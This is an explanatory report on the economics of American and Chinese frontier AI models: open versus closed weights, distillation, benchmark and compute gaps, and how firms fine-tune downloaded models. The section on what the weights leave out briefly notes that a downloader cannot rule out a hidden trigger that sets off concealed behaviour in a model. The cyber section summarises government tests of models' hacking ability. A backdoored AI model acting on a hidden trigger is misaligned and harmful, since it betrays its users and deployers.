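# Access to American AI Models, Chinese Catch-Up and the Return on Training

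## The two arguments and the terms they use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A handful of American companies build most of them, spend billions of dollars a year on the work, and try to earn the money back by selling access to businesses and the public. Chinese companies follow some months behind with cheaper models, most of which they publish for anyone to download. American officials and companies disagree about how widely the American models should be available, and much of the disagreement is about money and competition with China rather than safety.

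The main thing a developer publishes or withholds is the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, though developers usually don't release the training data or the full training method. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells only access to the model, through an app or an API, a paid internet connection that returns the model's answers but not its weights.

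### Openness and the return on training

One side holds that wide access to American models ruins the business of making them. Laid out step by step, the reasoning runs:

1. Developing a frontier model costs a great deal, and most of the money goes on finding out what works.
2. A developer that sells or publishes the model hands outsiders part of what the money bought.
3. Rivals use it to build a comparable model for far less.
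4. Having less to recover, they can charge less or give the weights away.
5. The original developer has to cut prices before it has earned back its costs, and investors stop paying for the next model.

Few people assert the whole chain. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) states the middle part conditionally, saying that if officials' allegations of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) are right, Chinese companies used American models to develop comparable ones at lower cost, then released subsidised versions in Western markets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts part of this. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he wrote that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. But his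 stated worry is military power rather than lost sales. He rejects a ban on open-weight models and calls the harmless ones a public good.

The last step comes mostly from people who follow the industry's finances. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations that depend on frontier AI staying "scarce, indispensable and lucrative", according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. This step is also the most open to doubt, since customers may keep paying for the best model even when a cheap one is a few months behind. The companies with the most to gain from the argument are among those making it. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that scrutiny of open-weight models could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors.

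### Restriction and lost revenue

The opposing argument starts from the same expensive training and ends up somewhere else:

1. Developers pay for training out of sales, and out of money from investors who expect sales.
2. Limits on who may buy a model cut its revenue and its number of users.
3. With less revenue, the developer buys less compute and trains a weaker successor.
4. The customers it turned away do not go without AI. They buy a Chinese model or download one.
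5. Chinese developers collect the income, users and reputation that the Americans gave up, and the American lead shrinks from both ends.

Nathan Lambert stresses the first of these premises in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects. He sees the long-run contest between open and closed models as more about economics than ability, because only real revenue brings in more investment. Williams's *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026) focuses on the end of the chain, warning that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

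"Restriction" refers to several different policies in this debate, and people mix them up. A government can stop the sale of advanced chips to China, forbid American companies to use Chinese models, or limit who may buy American models, as the US export directive of June 2026 did. A developer can also limit who may buy its own models. The argument above concerns limits on selling American models, and evidence about the other policies may not apply to them. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, argue that chip controls pushed Chinese developers towards efficient, open-weight models, and that a ban on open-weight models would leave American companies paying a premium for AI that everyone else gets cheaply. Even if both claims are right, they can't be used to estimate how much Anthropic would cut its research if it lost a tenth of its customers. Neither can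 the open letter in support of open-weight models, which more than 50 technology companies backed in July, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026).

### Where the money goes

Both arguments turn on which costs a developer pays once and which it pays again with every customer.

Developers begin work on a model by experimenting. They train small versions, generate artificial training data and try out ideas, most of which customers never see. In the main training that follows, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. The developer then trains the model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. After that, the developer can serve the model, which means running it to answer customers' requests.

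Everything before serving is a one-off cost, the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. Serving costs recur with each token. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that developers use to measure and price usage.

The training run itself (the computation that produces the weights) is a small part of the one-off costs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the final runs of the models it released took 9.6% of that. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. In the purest case of the first argument's cheap catch-up, a follower who knew in advance exactly what worked could, on the OpenAI estimate, repeat the result for about a tenth of the compute bill.

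Nobody knows that much in advance, and even MiniMax and Z.ai spent more than three-quarters of their research compute on something other than final runs. If followers could skip most experiments, final runs should take a clearly larger share of their research compute than of OpenAI's. MiniMax fits that prediction, though its share drops to about 12% if its video models are left out of the final runs. Z.ai does not fit it. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies, with wide error bars on each. The gap is much larger in dollars, with the two Chinese companies spending roughly $110 million and $190 million on other research compute against OpenAI's $4.5 billion. But they were also further from the frontier, so the difference does not measure what they saved by learning from others.

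AI companies recover what they spend on training by serving customers. The research group Epoch AI estimated, partly from press reports, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company's filing for a share offering listed $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense and $16.286 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026. Most of that compute still went to research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put the share used to serve customers at less than a third, or under $3 billion. That left more than $13 billion of revenue for research, salaries and everything else.

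Both arguments are about that surplus. Limits on sales would shrink it directly. A rival with little research to pay for could set prices close to the cost of serving and force Anthropic to give up the surplus to its customers. For now the surplus is growing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculated that Anthropic's compute bill fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, because revenue grew much faster than compute did.

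The surplus also has to arrive quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. Lead time, the months after release in which a model has no close substitute at a much lower price, is therefore important. The 80% figure is not itself a sign of Chinese competition, though. Anthropic's older models lose sales mainly when customers move to its newer ones, and a company whose revenue grows 14-fold in a year would earn most of it from recent products anyway.

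### Degrees of access

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale, and what a rival can learn changes at each point along it. Irene Solaiman argued for treating release as a gradient in a 2023 paper. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) still recommends that paper as a foundation, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea.

| Who can use the model | What a rival can learn |
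|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Nothing from the model itself. Papers, rumours and departing employees may reveal methods, and an announced result proves that something is possible. |
| Vetted customers | The same, plus whatever those customers pass on. The developer knows who is asking. |
| Anyone who pays, through an app or API | Answers to any question the model does not refuse, in large numbers. The developer can keep records, set limits and close accounts. |
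| Anyone who downloads the weights | The model's design, all its learned numbers, and as many answers as the rival has compute to produce. Usually not the training data or recipe. |
| Anyone, with training data and code as well | Most of what it takes to repeat the training, given enough compute. Meinhardt and colleagues call this level uncommon. |

Published weights are the only form of access a developer cannot withdraw. If it finds a competitor harvesting answers through its API, it can cut off the account. Some knowledge escapes even when a model is closed. Denain and Wu list ways in which a follower learns from the leader: through publications and rumours, by training on a frontier model's outputs, by studying its behaviour to work out how its developer built it, or by learning that something can be done. Withdrawing a model from sale blocks the training on outputs and the study of behaviour,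 but does little about rumours or the knowledge that something is possible.

Income is highest somewhere in the middle of the scale, where anyone can pay to use the model but only the developer can run it. Shao and Graylin point out that developers who publish weights can still charge for a managed service, since most users do not want to run their own hardware. But other companies can then host the same model and compete on price.

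This is why both arguments can be true at once. The answers a customer pays for are the same answers a rival would train on. For any group of customers, the developer's net gain from opening access is

*G = R − L*

where *R* is the profit from serving that group and *L* is the future profit the developer loses because the group's access helps rivals catch up. People who fear openness are saying that *L* is large, and people who fear restriction are saying that *R* is large. Neither claim contradicts the other. The sign of *G* can also differ from one customer to the next: a hospital in Ohio brings in revenue and leaks almost nothing, while an anonymous account that submits millions of questions on behalf of a competitor may cost far more than it pays. *R* can include more than money, too, because Interconnects suggests that closed developers may be able to train their models directly on feedback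 from users.

The result of the calculation is different for one company than for American developers as a group. A rival that learns from Anthropic's model also takes customers from OpenAI, so part of *L* falls on a company that had no say in the decision. Each developer therefore has reason to sell more freely than is best for the group. Similarly, a customer refused by one American company can go to another, so Chinese models become the obvious alternative only if a limit binds all American companies.

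### What "catching up" means

The most common meaning is matching scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI found, using its own index of many benchmarks, that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the closed frontier since January 2026. Such scores are useful but easy to inflate. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers often report their own results, and that US government testers have found that many leading models perform differently in independent tests. The lag also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see beforehand.

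Usefulness, the ability to do a customer's work as well as the leading model does, is harder to match. How close a trailing model comes depends on the work. A model a year behind may sort invoices just as well as the leader. One investor, speaking to Axios, guessed that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, with the remaining 5% perhaps going to OpenAI or Anthropic. But the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which, according to Interconnects, keeps open models in "perpetual catch-up".

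Another kind of catching up is being able to build the next model without help. Test scores don't measure this ability, because a model trained largely on another model's answers can get the same score as one built from independent research. The difference shows only when the follower can no longer learn from the leader's models or tries to surpass them. Amodei's claim that distillation brings Chinese developers close but never level is about this kind of catching up.

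The two sides often misunderstand each other because their arguments depend on different meanings of "catch-up". A rival threatens the return on a training run as soon as it offers a useful enough model at a much lower price, however it obtained that model. The fear that China will take the technological lead is justified only if Chinese developers can advance on their own. A benchmark gap of a few months doesn't show whether either condition has been met.

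### The developers and their release policies

Epoch AI counts OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI among the world's top frontier developers. As of December 2026, Anthropic sells access to its Claude models but does not publish their weights. OpenAI and Google do the same with their flagships, GPT and Gemini, but publish the weights of some less capable models. SpaceXAI sells access to Grok and has published the software behind its coding agent. Meta was for years the best-known American advocate of open weights, and many Chinese developers began by building on its Llama models, but the strongest American open-weight model is now Amazon's Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that in early December Ergo was about six months behind the closed frontier, while the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was three months behind. The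 chipmaker Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines also publish weights. Nvidia has an obvious reason to, because it sells more chips when more people run their own models.

Chinese developers usually publish their models. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi all release open-weight models, and Alibaba publishes much of its Qwen family while keeping some of its strongest models for paying customers. Baidu favoured closed models until June 2025, when it published Ernie 4.5. Licences have also become less restrictive. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Alibaba restricted some sizes of its 2024 model Qwen 2.5 to research, and that DeepSeek limited large-scale commercial use of V3. They contrast these with the more capable Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, released in 2025 under licences that let almost anyone, including American competitors, use, change and redistribute them.

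## How far Chinese developers are behind, and how much compute explains

Estimates made in 2026 put the best Chinese models about two to eight months behind the best American ones. The range matters commercially because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models no more than six months old. A rival two months behind competes with much of what Anthropic sells, but at eight months it competes mostly with models that customers have already left. The estimates vary partly because the gap differs between models and between kinds of work, and partly because of how the gap is calculated.

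### Turning scores into months

To express a gap in months, researchers take a Chinese model's test score and find the date when the American frontier reached that level. But the frontier moves in jumps, so an older American model rarely has exactly the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, lists three ways to handle this. Counting back to the last frontier model below the Chinese score overstates the gap, while counting back to the first one above it understates it. scaling01 prefers the third method, which fits a smooth line through each country's releases and measures the distance between the lines.

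The estimated lag for DeepSeek's V4 depends heavily on which OpenAI model it is compared with. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), places the model above GPT-5.2 and slightly below GPT-5.4 on standard reasoning tests. V4 came out in late April 2026, more than four months after GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and seven weeks after GPT-5.4 (early March 2026). DeepSeek itself put the lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months", although the comparison with GPT-5.4 would have supported a shorter one.

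Raschka measures an open model's lag by counting the days back to the first closed model that scored at least as high on an index that Artificial Analysis, a testing company, designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1's score, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed, because the count rises by one each day until a better open model appears. The gap also depends on the starting date. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot had unveiled the model on 23 October. For a customer who wants paid access and doesn't need the weights, the gap was 52 days at that point.

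Index points can also be converted into months, but this gives a different estimate of the lag. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in 2026, which corresponds to 8 points on its index. The frontier on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months. The jumps may account for part of the difference. The first closed model to pass an open model's score usually passes it by some distance, so the matching date comes late and the gap looks short. Percentages are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, but this can't be converted into a lead time without knowing how long the last 2.7% takes to gain.

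A lag in months can also understate a difference in usefulness. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that models can complete half the time. Open models were about 4.4 months behind. Since the task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, the best closed model could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the best open model could. If the closed model could complete ten-hour tasks half the time, the open model could complete tasks of just under six hours at the same rate.

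### What general tests show

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average; the gap was never less than four months and once reached fourteen. Epoch AI describes the lag of open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, as roughly constant, though it varies from one release to the next. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Raschka's figures show no steady decline: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for R1, and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

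The best-documented disagreement is over V4. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, put it about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from exam marking that treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*P = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))*

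Fitting this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks put all the models on one scale. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Since each 200-point lead triples the odds of success, GPT-5.5's odds on any task were about 12 times V4's. The closest American match for V4 was GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI noted that on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

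CAISI's scores show where the two accounts part:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting tools in another programming language; not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
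| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; semi-private set) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 matched Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics, where every strong model scored close to full marks, but fell well short on the suite's harder tests of coding, puzzles and hacking. Developers could not have trained on the PortBench questions, and few outsiders had seen the ARC-AGI-2 set, so preparation for public tests may have raised V4's other scores. The tests also measure different skills, which could also explain the difference, and the table cannot separate the two explanations. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the American lead, but it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check its own set-up. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* also judged that the model felt further behind than DeepSeek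 admitted. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, saw no evidence in V4 that Chinese companies were narrowing the gap and thought it might be widening.

In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, which put it third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which was then twelve weeks old. K3 came first on a test of automating office software and second on a private test of long knowledge-work projects, so Chinese models do not always do worse when the questions are secret. However, its hallucination rate, which measures how readily a model makes up an answer, was 51%, up from 39% for its predecessor.

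In October Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* listed K3's successor in fourth place with 55 points. K3 had scored 57, but on an older version of the index. On the newer version it scores 44, according to *Aufholjagd* (Schock, 2026), a second-hand German report, which also put K3.1 Pro three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that by early December K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. The gap had widened because of new American releases. Mozilla describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle, so it will look smaller just after a Chinese release than just after an American one.

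Fixed sets of tests also distort comparisons, because the gap in scores narrows over time whether or not followers gain ground on newer work. On one set from the early years of chatbots, SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2 at 39.9. By December 2024 GPT-4o scored 95.5 and DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer show much of a lead.

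### The British and American hacking tests

A week after K3's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published a much less favourable result from testing how well K3 could attack computer systems. This skill draws on long chains of planning, programming and correction, and governments watch it because it is dangerous.

The first of their two tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 real, recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser, and measures how close the model gets to turning each into a working attack. The stages start with reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, then move to reading and writing its memory, and end with running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32.2%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, until then the strongest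 open-weight model at hacking, scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder. K3 never reached the final stage, whereas UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

For the second test, the institutes gave each model a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines and let it attack. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Within a limit of 100 million tokens, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the best two American models had done so in six and seven.

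The institutes called the results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements allowed only a selection of tests, and K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to see the most those models could do. Paying customers get the models with safeguards on, so the comparison describes what the developers had built better than what they were selling. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability*, noted that the institutes did not name the American models behind the average. Without those names, nobody can convert a gap of 44 percentage points into a lag in months.

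AISI measured the lag in months during the same period, for slightly older models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 level with an American model four months older on 70 short hacking tasks, and with one almost seven months older on simulated networks. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. A modest lag in time is consistent with a huge gap in scores because two American models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. K3 had not made that jump. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would do so.

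In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's October model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest one. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability. Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so Moonshot caught up much of the way without building a new model from scratch. The scores do not show where the ingredients of that further training came from.

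### A tenfold difference in compute

Chinese developers have kept this pace on far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. The comparison leaves out Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, so the tenfold figure is only a rough indication of the gap between the two countries' leading developers.

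Epoch AI's estimates for individual models show the same pattern, although Epoch labels the American ones speculative. GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months later, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, about a sixteenth as many, and scored 145 on the index against GPT-5's 150. xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 120 times as many operations as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 147.

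Less compute means smaller training runs, fewer customers served and fewer experiments, and the loss of experiments may do the most harm. Experiments take most of a developer's research compute because researchers cannot tell from theory which ideas will work. A change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, or make its training unstable, so researchers have to test promising ideas again at larger sizes, and most of the ideas fail. A developer that tests 200 ideas, each with 2% of the final run's compute, uses four times as much compute on those tests as on the final run. A developer with a tenth of the compute budget must test fewer ideas or test them at smaller sizes, where the results predict the final run less reliably.

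If ability depended on compute alone and every developer's budget grew at the same rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's current ability once its own budget had grown tenfold. A seven-month lag would therefore require budgets to grow tenfold every seven months. Anthropic's spending is growing far more slowly. Its compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 was running at about 2.6 times the annual rate that Epoch AI estimated for 2025, and at that pace tenfold growth takes nearly two years. The calculation is crude, but the mismatch is large enough that it would probably remain even if the estimates were well off. Either the leading Chinese developers have much more compute than MiniMax and Z.ai, or they get more out of each unit of it than the Americans did at the same level, or both.

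### Whether efficient engineering can cover the difference

Epoch AI doubts that clever engineering is enough to close the gap, because a saving in compute narrows it only if it helps the developer with less compute more than its rival. If both learn to train a model with half the compute, the developer with ten times as much still has a tenfold advantage.

Chinese developers would therefore have to find improvements faster than their American rivals, or keep them to themselves. Epoch AI sees several reasons to expect the opposite:

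- Finding improvements takes experiments, and experiments take compute.
- Some of the best ideas, including the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, save proportionally more in larger training runs, which favours whoever can afford them.
- American companies can outbid Chinese ones for researchers. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a difference of about two to one after allowing for the cost of living.
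- Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, produced modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and the first reasoning models.

Epoch AI concedes that some of those inventions may not have needed much compute, which weakens the last point. Copying published methods helps followers, but leaders copy them too. Epoch AI thinks distillation could reduce the compute Chinese developers need severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It calls its evidence limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that closes the gap.

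The opposing argument is that scarcity has made Chinese engineers better. A company short of chips has to get more out of each one, and it can risk an unusual design because it loses less if a run fails. An American developer whose final run is many times larger has more reason to stick to a proven design. Epoch AI accepts this much, and cites two of DeepSeek's inventions: MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute.

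V4 is a more recent example. An ordinary language model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length. V4 merges its records of earlier tokens into fewer entries, and in some layers it uses only the most relevant ones. With a million tokens of text, the larger version of V4 needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much memory for those records as DeepSeek's previous model, released less than five months earlier. This improvement took original engineering and could not have been distilled from an American chatbot.

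But this engineering did not bring V4 level with the frontier, and it does not meet Epoch AI's condition for long, because DeepSeek published the design and American developers can use it. Recent Chinese progress has also come from scaling up models, as American developers do, as well as from using compute more efficiently. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights), nearly triple the one trillion in the company's previous generation.

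It is harder to establish whether scarcity caused the inventions, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with plenty of chips. The idea has some support, since some companies that had plenty seem to have used them wastefully. Epoch AI regards xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 as inefficient for their size and guesses that the same is true of Doubao Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance. Still, scarcity can improve a company's engineering and leave it with a worse model than it would have built with more chips. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, who has reason to present Chinese progress favourably, has said that the gap with America may be widening.

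Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are spending enormous sums on data centres while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Chinese companies partly get around the controls by using smuggled chips and renting computers abroad. American companies can also use their additional compute to run more copies of their best models and speed up their research.

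### What keeps the gap steady

Nathan Lambert of Interconnects was surprised that the American advantage in compute had not produced a growing lead over open models. He added that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, so the lead may have grown somewhat in ways that benchmarks don't measure. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the lag has stayed the same because the ratio of compute between the two sides has stayed about the same.

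The steady lag does not show whether Chinese developers depend on American models or can keep up by themselves. People on both sides of the access debate cite it as evidence, with one side arguing that Chinese developers must depend on American models because they always arrive a few months later and never first. If the American frontier at time *t* stands at *A(t)*, a follower that copies everything after a delay of *d* months stands at *A(t − d)*. So does a follower that copies nothing but started *d* months late and works at the same pace. A mixture in which one influence grows as another shrinks can produce the same lag, for instance if Chinese developers lost ground on compute and made it up by learning more from American models. The charts would differ only if American releases stopped, in which case the copier would stall after *d* months, or if a Chinese model took the lead, which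 had not happened on Epoch AI's index by the end of 2025.

Even the steadiness of the measured gap partly depends on when American developers release their models. All these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download, and Raschka notes that American developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If an American developer holds back its best model for three months, the measured gap shrinks by up to three months even if Chinese developers make no progress.

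## What a rival gains when a model or method is published

Most of the evidence about what a rival gains from published weights comes from Western companies that downloaded Chinese models, because the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. American officials fear a transfer from American companies to Chinese ones, but the technical gains should be much the same.

### What a downloader can do

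The simplest use of a published model is to run it without paying its developer, though whoever downloads it must pay for hardware, electricity and staff. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, estimates that a model the size of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, so one copy requires about ten of Nvidia's H100 chips or three of the newer GB300s. Whether this saves money depends on how busy the chips are. Matsuoka cites a study in which a million tokens from identical H100 hardware cost from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how many requests came in. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, argues that a company using AI off the shelf will almost always pay more for an open model than for a closed one, because large hosted services spread their costs over many customers.

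A downloader can also adapt the model to a particular kind of work. Harvey, an American company that sells AI to law firms, did this with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes about 1,750 practice assignments, each with a partner's request, a client's documents and a checklist. K3 practised on them through reinforcement learning, with another model grading its attempts. Harvey left K3's own weights alone and trained small additions to them, a technique called LoRA. Where the model has a grid *W* of *n* × *n* learned numbers, LoRA uses

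*W + BA*

in which *B* is *n* × *r*, *A* is *r* × *n*, and *r* is small. Harvey set *r* to 64. If *n* is 7,000, the company trains about 900,000 numbers instead of 49 million.

The adapted model, Tenet, fully completed almost twice as many of Harvey's test assignments as K3, a gain of nine percentage points, but still left about four in five incomplete. It also did better than K3 on other companies' tests that it had not been trained on. Fireworks AI, which helped with the training, put the cost per task at $5.92 for Tenet and $5.62 for K3.

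The work used about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months, or 216,000 chip-hours if they ran nonstop. Matsuoka's assumptions imply that a similar chip costs about $2.75 an hour to own and run. At that rate, the computing would have cost about $600,000. Salaries and the cost of the legal experts who helped write the training data would add to that.

Cursor, an American maker of programming software, continued a Chinese model's training on a much larger scale. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing open models on their knowledge of code and their speed. Cursor continued K2.5's main training, this time mostly on code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

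According to Cursor's *Composer*, 85% of the compute behind the next version, Composer 2.5, went into Cursor's own training, and the other 15% went into Moonshot's base model, K2.5. Composer 2.5 came within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 on two public coding tests, though it was 13 points behind GPT-5.5 on one of them. Downloading K2.5 saved Cursor relatively little final training compute, but it also saved Cursor from repeating the experiments Moonshot had run to develop the model, which the 85% figure appears to leave out.

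Rivals can also use published weights to study a model's design. The American start-up Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model from scratch, but says that one central part "largely follows DeepSeek-V3". That part is a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains many small networks and only a few of them work on each token. Inkling runs six out of 256 for each token, plus two more that always run, so only 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek had also described its design in a technical report, and the weights let engineers check that description against a working model.

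Finally, a downloader can use the model as a teacher, and a better one than an API provides. At each step a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. An API customer sees the finished text, while whoever runs the weights can read all the probabilities. Epoch AI notes that distillation originally meant training on these full probabilities. If the teacher gives token *x* the probability *p(x)* and the student gives it *q(x)*, the student learns by reducing

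*−Σ p(x) log q(x)*

over all possible tokens. With text alone, it can only reduce *−log q(x\*)*, where *x\** is the token the teacher happened to produce. Suppose the teacher gives "quickly" a 60% chance and "fast" 30%. The text contains just one of the two words, and the student would need many answers to the same prompt to learn the proportions.

Cursor used full probabilities for the narrow purpose of training extra layers that predict several tokens ahead, so that Composer 2 could answer faster. Thinking Machines could have used Kimi K2.5's probabilities too, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) mentions only that it trained on data the model generated. One likely reason is that full probabilities are hard to use unless both models divide text into the same tokens. The more dependable advantage of having the weights may be that nobody can limit how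 many questions a rival asks the model.

Developers can publish a model's weights and still keep legal rights over it. Meinhardt and colleagues note that the licence for Kimi K2 requires services with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model. After reports that Cursor's Composer 2 used Kimi K2.5, Moonshot said that Cursor had access through an "authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). But a licence is a weaker barrier than secrecy, because the developer has to discover a breach and then enforce its rights, perhaps in a foreign court.

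### What the weights leave out

The weights do not contain the training data. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the American investment firm Sequoia, points out that a downloader cannot recover the full training text, see what the developer filtered out, or prove that no rare trigger sets off hidden behaviour. A rival therefore cannot repeat the training from the beginning with improvements and can only build on the model it has.

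A rival can also see from a finished model which choices its developer made, but not which alternatives the developer tried and rejected, or why. A company doesn't need this information just to use the model, but to build one ten times larger, it will have to find out for itself which choices stop working at that size.

A downloader also does not get the software and skill needed to train such a model. Lambert says that no truly open recipe exists for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models. Harvey ran into one of the difficulties because the systems training and running K3 did their arithmetic slightly differently. They therefore calculated different probabilities for the same text, which can destabilise training. Harvey used the platform of Fireworks AI, which had built the two systems to agree as closely as possible.

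Having a model's weights also doesn't guarantee access to the next model. Sequoia argues that if Chinese companies stopped publishing, existing Western products would keep working but fall behind. Publishing could stop, since Reuters has reported that Chinese authorities discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models.

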